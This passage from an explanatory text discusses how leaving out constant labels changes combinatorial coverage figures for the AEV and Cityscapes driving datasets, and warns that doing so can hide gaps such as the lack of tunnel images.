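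So AEV's figure stays at 96.4%, while the Cityscapes figure could rise as high as 98.2%. Leaving out constant labels puts Cityscapes ahead of AEV if it has three of them, but not if it has only one or two. The most useful thing to know about the 89.8% is therefore how many labels never change, which anyone can count in the public data. With a company's private data, the reader would have to ask the company.

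The arithmetic can't show how many images contain each combination or how well any network performs on them.

Before leaving out a constant label, a reader also has to find out why it never changes. If part of the recording car is visible in every image because of where the camera is mounted, leaving out its label removes only combinations that this camera can't record. None of the Cityscapes validation images, which scored 82.9%, shows a tunnel, so their tunnel label is constant too. By the same formula, up to six of their labels could be constant, and leaving out all six would raise the coverage above 99%. But cars drive through tunnels, so the higher figure would hide the lack of tunnel images.
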